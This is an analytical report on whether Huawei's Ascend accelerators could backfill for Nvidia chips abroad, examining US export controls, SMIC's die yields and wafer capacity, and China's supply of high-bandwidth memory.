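# Can China Replace American AI Chips Abroad? Huawei's Output, Its Overseas Deployments and Demand at Home

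## The backfill question and the background to it

AI accelerators are packaged chips built for training or running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and it needs a U.S. government license to ship them to many countries. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group, sells a rival line called Ascend. If Washington refuses a license, delays it or attaches conditions, the foreign buyer might take Chinese accelerators instead, which people in the export-control debate call backfilling. How much China could backfill depends on how many accelerators its factories make, how many its own companies want, and how many Western chips those companies can get. American officials and analysts have argued about this since at least the spring of 2025, because the answer affects how hard Washington can bargain with countries that want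 AI computing.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued for selling American AI chips abroad in May 2025, a week after Trump toured Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. China "would love to sell the chips to these countries", Sacks said in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, and if America turned them away, "We will create a Huawei Belt and Road". (The Belt and Road is China's program of building infrastructure abroad.) In a post that the German broadcaster DW quoted, he applied the argument to allies in general, saying that every country will want AI and that rejecting them "will drive them into China's arms". TechSpot reported that Sacks still wanted to keep the most advanced chips out of China and allow easy sales only to allies that accept American security terms.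 By March 2026 he was treating the policy as a success, and Combs (2026), in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*, reported him calling the decision to sell to the UAE a turning point.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until the company announced his resignation on November 12, 2026, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that if the United States stays out of the Chinese market, "Huawei has got China covered, and Huawei has got everybody else covered", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says Huawei will take advantage*. By his count, half the world's AI researchers are in China, and he expected the chips and software they build on to win elsewhere too. His prediction concerns years of software development, so a shortage of Huawei chips in any one year does not refute it. Nvidia also had money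 at stake. Quartz reported Huang as saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent since the start of the Biden administration.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and on President Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argues that Huawei has too few chips to sell abroad. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, he estimated the total computing power that Huawei and Nvidia each produce by multiplying the performance of their chips by the number made. Even on generous assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei's total was about 5 percent of Nvidia's for 2025, and the share was smaller in later years. He thought it very unlikely that Beijing would send "any of its scarce domestically-produced compute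 to overseas data centers". He also estimated that the 35,000 Nvidia GB300s the United States planned to sell to the UAE equaled half the computing power of everything Huawei made in China that year. That estimate is roughly right only if each GB300 is counted as a module of two processors. At McGuire's ratio of five Ascend 910Cs to one Nvidia processor, 70,000 processors equal 350,000 910Cs, or 44 percent of the 800,000 in his high case.

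Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls, had already told Congress something similar on June 12, 2025, about three weeks after the warning from Sacks, a fellow administration official. Kessler said Huawei's capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips and that "most or all of that will be delivered to companies within China", as quoted in the news report *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, a warning that Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported too.

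Kessler's estimate now looks too low, unless it covered only part of Huawei's output. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025, four times Kessler's ceiling. Huawei built many of them from foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled, so an estimate of what China could make unaided would be smaller. Epoch AI's figure weakens McGuire's argument less than Kessler's, because McGuire had already used 800,000 as his high case. Epoch AI still puts Huawei's computing power in 2026 below 4 percent of Nvidia's. Feith (2026), in testimony on the Senate Banking Committee's site, made an argument similar to McGuire's and said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

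### The parts of an accelerator

"Chip" can mean a die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or the finished package that data center operators buy. Most leading accelerators combine processor dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base.

The processor dies do the arithmetic. Chipmaking equipment cannot print a die much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large dies in one package, and Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950 also have two each. HBM holds the data that the dies work on. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory dies, which is difficult, and place the stacks right beside the processor. The processor dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Its thousands of short connections carry far more data than the wiring of an ordinary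 circuit board. Mounting all these parts together is called packaging. A failure at that stage wastes good dies and good memory along with the package, so yield, the share of parts that work after manufacture, matters for both the dies and the finished accelerator.

Nvidia and Huawei both design accelerators and rely on other companies for most of the manufacturing.

| Part | For Nvidia | For Huawei |
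| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor dies | TSMC, in Taiwan | SMIC, China's leading chip foundry; also a stockpile of TSMC dies |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC; also stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Chinese packaging companies |

The scarcest part limits the number of finished accelerators. Processor dies are of little use without memory to mount beside them, though Huawei has found a partial way around this. Epoch AI infers that the Ascend 950PR, one of Huawei's 2026 models, uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM.

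### Measuring computing power

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a count of packages says little about computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise and faster to process. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half that speed, and 989.5 × 16 gives 15,832 again. The multiplication keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for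 calculations in which half the entries are zero. The TPP rules ignore it.)

Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,832 gives its value in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000 and makes it equivalent to about 0.5 of an H100. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 54,000 and it counts as 3.4 H100s. A year's output in H100-equivalents is the sum of each model's unit count multiplied by its ratio. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend units for 2026 converts to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

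The measure covers only peak arithmetic speed, which generally makes Huawei's chips look better than they are. McGuire notes that the Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has faster memory. But researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C delivered only about 60 percent of an H100's performance in practice. Nvidia's much more mature software is one likely reason.

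A data center that runs finished models rather than training new ones is often limited by how fast data moves in and out of memory. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. A government that mainly wants to run existing models could therefore find Huawei's offer less inferior than the H100-equivalents imply, if Huawei can deliver.

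### American controls up to May 2025

The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in 2020. The controls that matter most for backfilling came later:

- In October 2022 BIS barred exports to China of chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model with a TPP of 4,992. The rule set a threshold of 4,800 and applied only to chips that also exchanged data with one another above a certain speed. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links and the same arithmetic.
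- In October 2023 BIS removed the test for link speed and added a lower threshold for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. It also extended the license requirement to more than forty other countries, the Gulf states among them, to stop chips from reaching China through them.
- In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea. The restriction covers memory sold on its own, so it hit Chinese accelerator makers directly.
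- In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It exempted eighteen close allies from most limits and capped what most other countries could import. The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) calls that last step a formal rescission, but in its own announcement, BIS told enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal repeal later. A month later, Kessler justified the decision to Congress by saying that the rule was too complex, set arbitrary caps and caused diplomatic trouble, according to Nimitz Tech's summary of the hearing (2025).

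The end of the AI Diffusion Rule removed the caps but left the 2023 license requirement in place. Kessler confirmed at the same hearing that the Gulf deals had suspended no controls and that every export still needed BIS authorization. Washington could therefore still refuse or delay a sale to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and it remained unclear what a refused buyer would do next. On the day it dropped the rule, BIS also warned about the use of Ascend chips. The government changed the terms for China itself in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a January rule on chip sales, and TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) covers a later rule on renting chips abroad.

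### Three things called backfilling

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for transactions of very different sizes.

Replacing a bulk order of American chips means delivering enough accelerators to fill the large data centers the buying country wanted them for. The UAE sale in McGuire's comparison, for example, comes to almost 240,000 H100-equivalents if it is counted as 70,000 B300-type processors. That is more than a quarter of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

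A supplier can also win a small government project, such as a national computing center or a system for one ministry. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (2026) says Huawei has offered Egypt about 2,000 AI chips, and treats the offer as a sign that Huawei now feels ready to sell abroad. Depending on the model, 2,000 Ascend chips amount to 1,000 to 1,600 H100-equivalents, so the UAE order is at least 150 times as large. Huawei could fill many orders like Egypt's and still be unable to fill one like the UAE's. Small projects may still matter for Sacks's argument about standards, because engineers who learn Huawei's software may later buy more of its hardware.

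The third possibility is remote access, in which a Chinese cloud company rents out computing power and the foreign customer uses chips in another country without owning or importing them. The provider can sell access by the hour and take the capacity back when customers at home need it. The chips could be Ascends or Nvidia chips. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence that a Chinese company owned and operated a large cluster of AI chips in any data center outside China, so any sizable foreign customer at that date would have been renting machines inside China.

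### The exportable surplus

All three draw on the same pool of computing power, and a simple identity describes how much of it is available to foreigners in a given year:

exportable surplus = production + foreign chips obtained − domestic use

Every term is measured in H100-equivalents. Production is the output of Huawei and the other Chinese designers. Foreign chips obtained are the Western accelerators that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad. Rented chips are included because renting helps meet the same demand. Domestic use is the capacity that Chinese customers actually take up, including what they rent abroad. The surplus goes to foreign buyers or into storage.

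The second term matters even if no more Western chips leave China. A Chinese company that buys an H200 no longer needs the Ascends it would otherwise have ordered, and Huawei can sell those abroad. McGuire criticizes the US decision to allow H200 sales on these grounds, arguing that with enough H200s, China could export its own accelerators without slowing its data center buildout at home. In his scenario, three million H200s sold to China in one year would add three million H100-equivalents, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

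Domestic use is partly a political choice. Even if Chinese companies want far more accelerators than they can get, Beijing can decide to send some to Cairo. A shortage at home therefore doesn't rule out exports, but the harm to Chinese companies grows with the size of the order. Chinese AI companies would barely notice the loss of a few thousand accelerators, while an order on the scale of the UAE's would take a large part of a year's supply.

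## Making the processor dies

Through 2025, Huawei built its Ascend accelerators with stockpiled processor dies from TSMC and new ones from SMIC. The stockpile was expected to run out around mid-2026, so what Huawei can build from now on depends mostly on how many working dies Chinese factories make.

### The stock of TSMC dies

American rules have kept Huawei from ordering chips from TSMC since 2020, so Huawei ordered through an intermediary. Epoch AI estimates that it bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers this way in 2024 and names the Chinese company Sophgo as the intermediary. Sophgo denies having acted for Huawei, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. TSMC stopped the shipments after it and the chip-analysis company TechInsights uncovered the scheme.

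*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, estimated that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. The 910B uses one such die and the 910C uses two, so the stock would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs if no dies were lost in packaging. U.S. government officials gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies a lower figure of more than 2 million dies, enough for one million 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

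Both figures are large compared with what Huawei was building. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those accelerators contain about 2 million dies. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails, in which case Huawei needed about 2.5 million. The larger estimate of the stock would cover all of them without any dies from SMIC. SMIC did supply some, but a teardown of the 910C that Epoch AI cites found TSMC dies inside.

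In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI also assumes it will be used up by the end of this year.

### How SMIC makes 7-nanometer-class dies

"7-nanometer" names a manufacturing generation and no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip. The most advanced chipmakers print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers. One DUV exposure cannot print lines much closer together than about 80 nanometers, center to center, and a 7-nanometer-class chip needs lines less than half that far apart.

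SMIC uses multi-patterning to make lines closer together than the ones it prints. It prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and then removes the original lines so that only the film remains. Each original line leaves two thinner ones, which halves the spacing. Doing this twice divides the spacing by four. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. They inferred that SMIC had printed lines 128 nanometers apart and turned them into transistor fins 32 nanometers apart. The lowest layer of wiring, with lines 32.5 nanometers apart, also appears to need two rounds of the process.

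Ahmad and Wagner measured a density of 113 million transistors per square millimeter on N+3, slightly higher than on TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV. But every extra round of patterning adds manufacturing steps and often masks (the stencils for the pattern), and each new pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it. The extra steps take more machine time and create more chances to ruin a die.

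JP Morgan analysts estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished accelerator, against about three months for a similar process at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The comparison somewhat overstates SMIC's delay, because its eight months include packaging and TSMC's three do not. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* divides the eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days for the wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, or four to five months in total.

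Multi-patterning cannot be the whole explanation, because TSMC's first 7-nanometer processes also relied on DUV and took far less time. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better DUV machines, or slower and less automated factories.

A long production cycle delays the benefit of any expansion, although it does not in itself reduce monthly wafer output once a line is running steadily. A wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 will not become a finished Ascend until January 2027, so Huawei's output for 2026 depends on the capacity SMIC had between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Engineers also wait longer to see whether a process change has improved the yield.

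### Yield and the size of the die

A single flaw can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If flaws fall at random across the wafer and any one of them is fatal, the share of good dies is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters, and assumes that 70 percent of these dies work. That implies a defect density of −ln(0.70) / 137, or about 0.0026 fatal flaws per square millimeter, which is one for every 384 square millimeters. At that density, the 910C's die, which measures 665 square millimeters, would have a yield of exp(−1.73), or 18 percent. The Ascend 950's die, at about 400 square millimeters, would have a yield of exp(−1.04), or 35 percent.

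Smaller dies also fit the wafer better. The usual approximation for a round wafer 300 millimeters across, which allows for the incomplete dies at its edge, is:

dies per wafer ≈ π × 150² / area − π × 300 / √(2 × area)

The table combines the two formulas for a factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month. It illustrates how die size affects output and is not an estimate of SMIC's production.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Good dies a year |
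| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirin 9020 (phone) | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 | 77 million |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 | 12 million |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 3.4 million |

Cutting the area of the die by 40 percent gives Huawei three and a half times as many good dies from the same wafers, and twice as much working silicon by area. Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason for the smaller die, since the 950 depends on SMIC much more heavily than the 910C did. But each 950 has only 800 square millimeters of silicon for arithmetic, compared with 1,330 in a 910C, although N+3 packs transistors more tightly than SMIC's earlier processes.

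The table also shows why SMIC has given Ascends a fairly small share of its advanced wafers. From one wafer, SMIC can make 321 phone chips, or enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Patel and colleagues note that phone processors have been better business. To replace the 2.9 million TSMC dies at the yield in the table, SMIC would have to process about 200,000 wafers, or 17,000 a month for a year.

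Published estimates of the real yield are scarce and mostly second-hand. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, citing a fragment of the bank's research found on social media, reports that Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's AI dies to yield 30 percent by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* gives a yield of about 20 percent for the large chips of Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei that also uses SMIC. Both figures are above the 18 percent in the table. If 30 percent is right for the 910C's die, the same formula gives 48 percent for the 950's and about 17 million good dies a year. Designers can also switch off the broken part of some flawed dies and sell them as slower products.

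Using the Kirin 9020 phone chip's defect density for the 950 may understate the 950's defect density. SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 on N+2, which the market research company TrendForce described as the most stable and best-yielding advanced process in China. The 950 is on N+3, the next process.

### How many wafers there are

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer-class and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. But *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (Reuters, February 2026) relayed a figure of fewer than 20,000 for the whole country, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years.

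Part of the gap may be the difference between a factory's capacity and its actual output. Still, 45,000 looks high. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2025 for all chips at 22 nanometers and below, a much broader category, and expects 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026.

SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, had its first $3 billion quarter and told customers to expect higher prices (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). The utilization figure covers the whole company, including its many lines for older kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence of how busy the 7-nanometer lines are.

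Export controls have slowed the expansion but not stopped it. Washington usually signals new restrictions well in advance, and Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the equipment, often follow six months later or not at all. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese companies use the interval to order years' worth of machines. They also report that one older line of DUV scanners from the Dutch company ASML can make 7-nanometer-class chips, and that ASML may still sell it to China, even to some SMIC sites.

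Huawei may also have its own factories. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026, and that the three together could exceed the capacity SMIC then had on similar lines. It is unclear who owns the plants. Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans for its own plants, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*, but Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs them. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also say that Huawei created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

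Buying equipment is much easier than getting good yields from it. In 2025, 3DTested doubted that a Huawei factory could already make dies fit for a data center, and in 2026 Tom's Hardware described two dedicated plants as still being added. Huawei's plants could add a lot to supply in 2027 or later, but this year's output shows little sign of them.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, a domestic rival, because the government told it to. Controls that name only SMIC would then cover a smaller share of Chinese production.

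### Whether dies limit Huawei's output

Patel and colleagues argue that the supply of processor dies no longer limits Huawei's output. They forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 and that high-bandwidth memory would then become the limit. They estimate that 20,000 wafers a month, at most, would produce millions of Ascend dies per month, but they probably mean per year, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million of the 910C's dies even before any fail. They also cite Beijing's requests in trade talks, which were about memory and not lithography machines or access to TSMC.

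This can be checked against Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, made up of 430,000 910Cs and about 1.07 million 950s. If SMIC made all the dies for these chips, it would need nearly 11,000 wafers a month, assuming the yields in the table and that one package in five fails. Any leftover TSMC dies used in the 910Cs would reduce that number, which could be as low as 4,400 wafers a month.

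If SMIC has 45,000 wafers a month, Huawei needs at most a quarter of them, and dies are plentiful. If the whole country has fewer than 20,000, Huawei could need more than half. Huawei's phone chips are made on the same lines and take about 2,600 wafers a month for every ten million phones. Other AI chip companies want wafers too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. An industry insider quoted in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* said that "the key bottleneck is still the quality and quantity of the output".

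JP Morgan's forecast for 2026 also leaves Huawei fewer spare dies than SemiAnalysis's does. On this forecast, Huawei has enough only because the 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 800,000 to 850,000 dies of about 700 square millimeters, according to 3DTested, enough for at most 425,000 910Cs. The same wafers would yield about four times as many 950 dies, enough for roughly 1.7 million 950s before packaging losses.

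TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) takes the most pessimistic view of SMIC. It judged that N+3 would not be viable for data center chips because their dies are so much larger than a phone chip's that yields would be too low. That objection is fair for a die of 665 or 800 square millimeters, but weaker for the 950, which SMIC already makes on N+3 with dies half the maximum size. Another TechInsights analysis, *The $100 Billion Question*, allowed that smaller dies combined with advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes.

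The 950PR, the version of the 950 that appears to do without high-bandwidth memory, offers a better argument that SMIC limits Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues reached their conclusion before it went on sale, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei has since planned about 750,000 950PRs for 2026, half of Epoch AI's total, and Tom's Hardware expects even that to fall short of demand. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory cannot explain why Huawei does not make more of them, but wafer supply, yield or packaging could.

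Memory therefore probably limits output of the 910C and the 950DT more than dies do, while dies may well be the limit on the 950PR. Epoch AI assumes that memory will be the limit through 2028, and acknowledges that its forecasts become upper bounds if dies or packaging run short first. The balance could also change if Huawei designs accelerators with more computing power per gigabyte of scarce memory, because each one would then need more silicon from SMIC.

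## High-bandwidth memory as the limit on production

Epoch AI expects Huawei to build 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of them use high-bandwidth memory, which comes from a stockpile bought before the December 2024 export controls, from smugglers and, in small amounts, from Chinese makers. The other half appear to use ordinary low-power memory.

### Why running a model needs bandwidth

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An accelerator first reads the whole prompt (prefill), when it can work on thousands of tokens together. It then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). For each new token, it must again fetch from memory the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens.

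Suppose each weight is a one-byte (8-bit) number. The accelerator does two operations with each weight for every token, a multiplication and an addition. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can perform 1,000 trillion of these operations a second but can read only 4 trillion bytes, or 250 operations per byte. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to use each weight for about 125 tokens per read. The 950PR has the same processor dies but reads 1.6 trillion bytes a second, so it has to use each weight for about 310 tokens.

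A prompt of a few thousand tokens is well above both thresholds, but a single user's answer is far below them because it supplies only one token each time the accelerator reads the weights. Data center operators partly solve this by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. The accelerator still has to read each user's cache separately, and long conversations have large caches.

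### Why the stacks are hard to make

HBM is made of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones. Manufacturers stack eight, twelve or more DRAM dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) lists the production problems as heat stress, cracked dies, warping and failed bonds. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack, and even the leading makers have trouble with their newest twelve-layer products.

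For CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of the memory dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Die yield is low because the dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter requirements. If each layer carries the same independent risk of failure, a 70 percent success rate over eight layers means that each layer succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly.

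### The foreign stockpile

Washington announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers and had stock available for Chinese buyers. In total, it supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, and other suppliers and routes brought the stockpile to about 13 million.

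Each Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so the stockpile could supply:

13 million / 8 ≈ 1.6 million 910Cs

This is a ceiling. It leaves nothing for other Chinese companies or for the older 910B, and it ignores packaging failures. Epoch AI allows for all three:

- Huawei gets 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- By the end of 2025 it has built 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These contain 6.1 million stacks.
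- One package in five fails, so Huawei has used up 7.6 million stacks and has 2.8 million left.
- After further packaging losses, those are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in place of part of its stockpile in 2025. That brings the 2026 total to 430,000 910Cs, after which the stockpile is gone. Huawei could not simply use the stockpiled memory in the 950DT instead, because most of it is HBM2E, an older and slower generation.

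Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. They estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have built 1.175 million Ascends that year instead of 805,000. If Epoch AI is right that millions of stacks were left over, memory can't have been the only limit in 2025, unless Huawei was deliberately saving some.

For 2026, Patel and colleagues forecast production of 300,000 910Cs with only domestic HBM and more than 5 million with unlimited HBM. That comparison overstates how far output would rise if only the memory shortage ended. At the 18 percent yield calculated for the 910C's die, making 5 million 910Cs would use all of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have, leaving none for phone chips.

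### CXMT and XMC

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but it has only just begun to make HBM. Wang and colleagues forecast how many of its wafers will go to HBM, and Epoch AI estimates how much of that HBM Huawei will get.

| End of year | CXMT's total wafers a month | For HBM | HBM's share | Huawei's share of the HBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% |
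| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

Epoch AI assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

CXMT has enough wafers to make much more HBM if it gave up ordinary DRAM, but it currently has little commercial reason to. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary DRAM earns it higher margins than HBM and gives more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's operating margin was about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary DRAM. The company does not mention HBM in the prospectus for its stock market listing, although it plans to spend 20.5 billion yuan of the proceeds on production lines and DRAM technology.

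The forecast therefore depends on the government pressing CXMT to move wafers to HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that it will, that CXMT's technology will improve and that Chinese demand for AI computing will keep growing. The assumption about government pressure seems reasonable, since state investors own more than 30 percent of CXMT and Beijing badly wants domestic accelerators. But the figure of 100,000 wafers for 2028 is a judgment about what Beijing will demand, and CXMT has announced no such plan.

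While the global memory shortage lasts, switching wafers to HBM is more expensive for CXMT because it gives up profitable sales of other memory. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) gives a headline figure of a five- to sevenfold rise in memory costs since early 2025. Wang and colleagues expect DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027. Micron also expects the market to stay tight beyond 2027, according to Chinese news site 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*.

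The latest reported yields are close to what Wang and colleagues assumed. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that CXMT plans to start limited production of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, by the end of 2026, even though only 20 to 30 percent of its output is usable. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield of about 70 percent, the same wafers would give nearly three times as many stacks. Reuters' sources also said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests and would cost more than foreign HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027.

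That timing casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that domestic HBM will supply 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator, so HBM3E wafers that CXMT starts in December will not be in finished Ascends until about May 2027. To reach 240,000, Huawei would need a good supply of CXMT's earlier HBM3, which was still unstable in June according to Wang and colleagues, or of a custom design that neither company has described. The estimate also assumes that each 950DT has 96 gigabytes. The same memory would supply only 160,000 of the 144-gigabyte version that Huawei announced in 2025.

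Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM capacity to fall because other chip designers are competing for it. Cambricon's new 690 has 196 gigabytes of HBM3, according to a broker's report quoted by 观察者网, as much memory as two of Huawei's smaller 950DTs. Alibaba, which also designs accelerators, is a major CXMT customer and owns nearly 4 percent of its shares. The capacity available to Huawei would still rise from about 22,500 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 65,000 two years later.

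### Designing around the shortage

The 950PR appears not to use HBM. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but half the bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks the memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Part of the evidence is that Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM. In a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory modules are also too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

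Huawei presents the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT's, HiZQ 2.0, as its own HBM designs. It has not said where or how they are made, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Epoch AI says HiBL could be a custom CXMT product somewhere between LPDDR and HBM. HiBL has only 40 percent of HiZQ's bandwidth.

The two versions fit the two stages of running a model. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where low bandwidth matters least, and keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it intends for decode and training. This is a sensible use of the memory it has. Patel and colleagues' objection to slower memory may hold for an accelerator that has to do all of this work, but Huawei has divided it between two chips.

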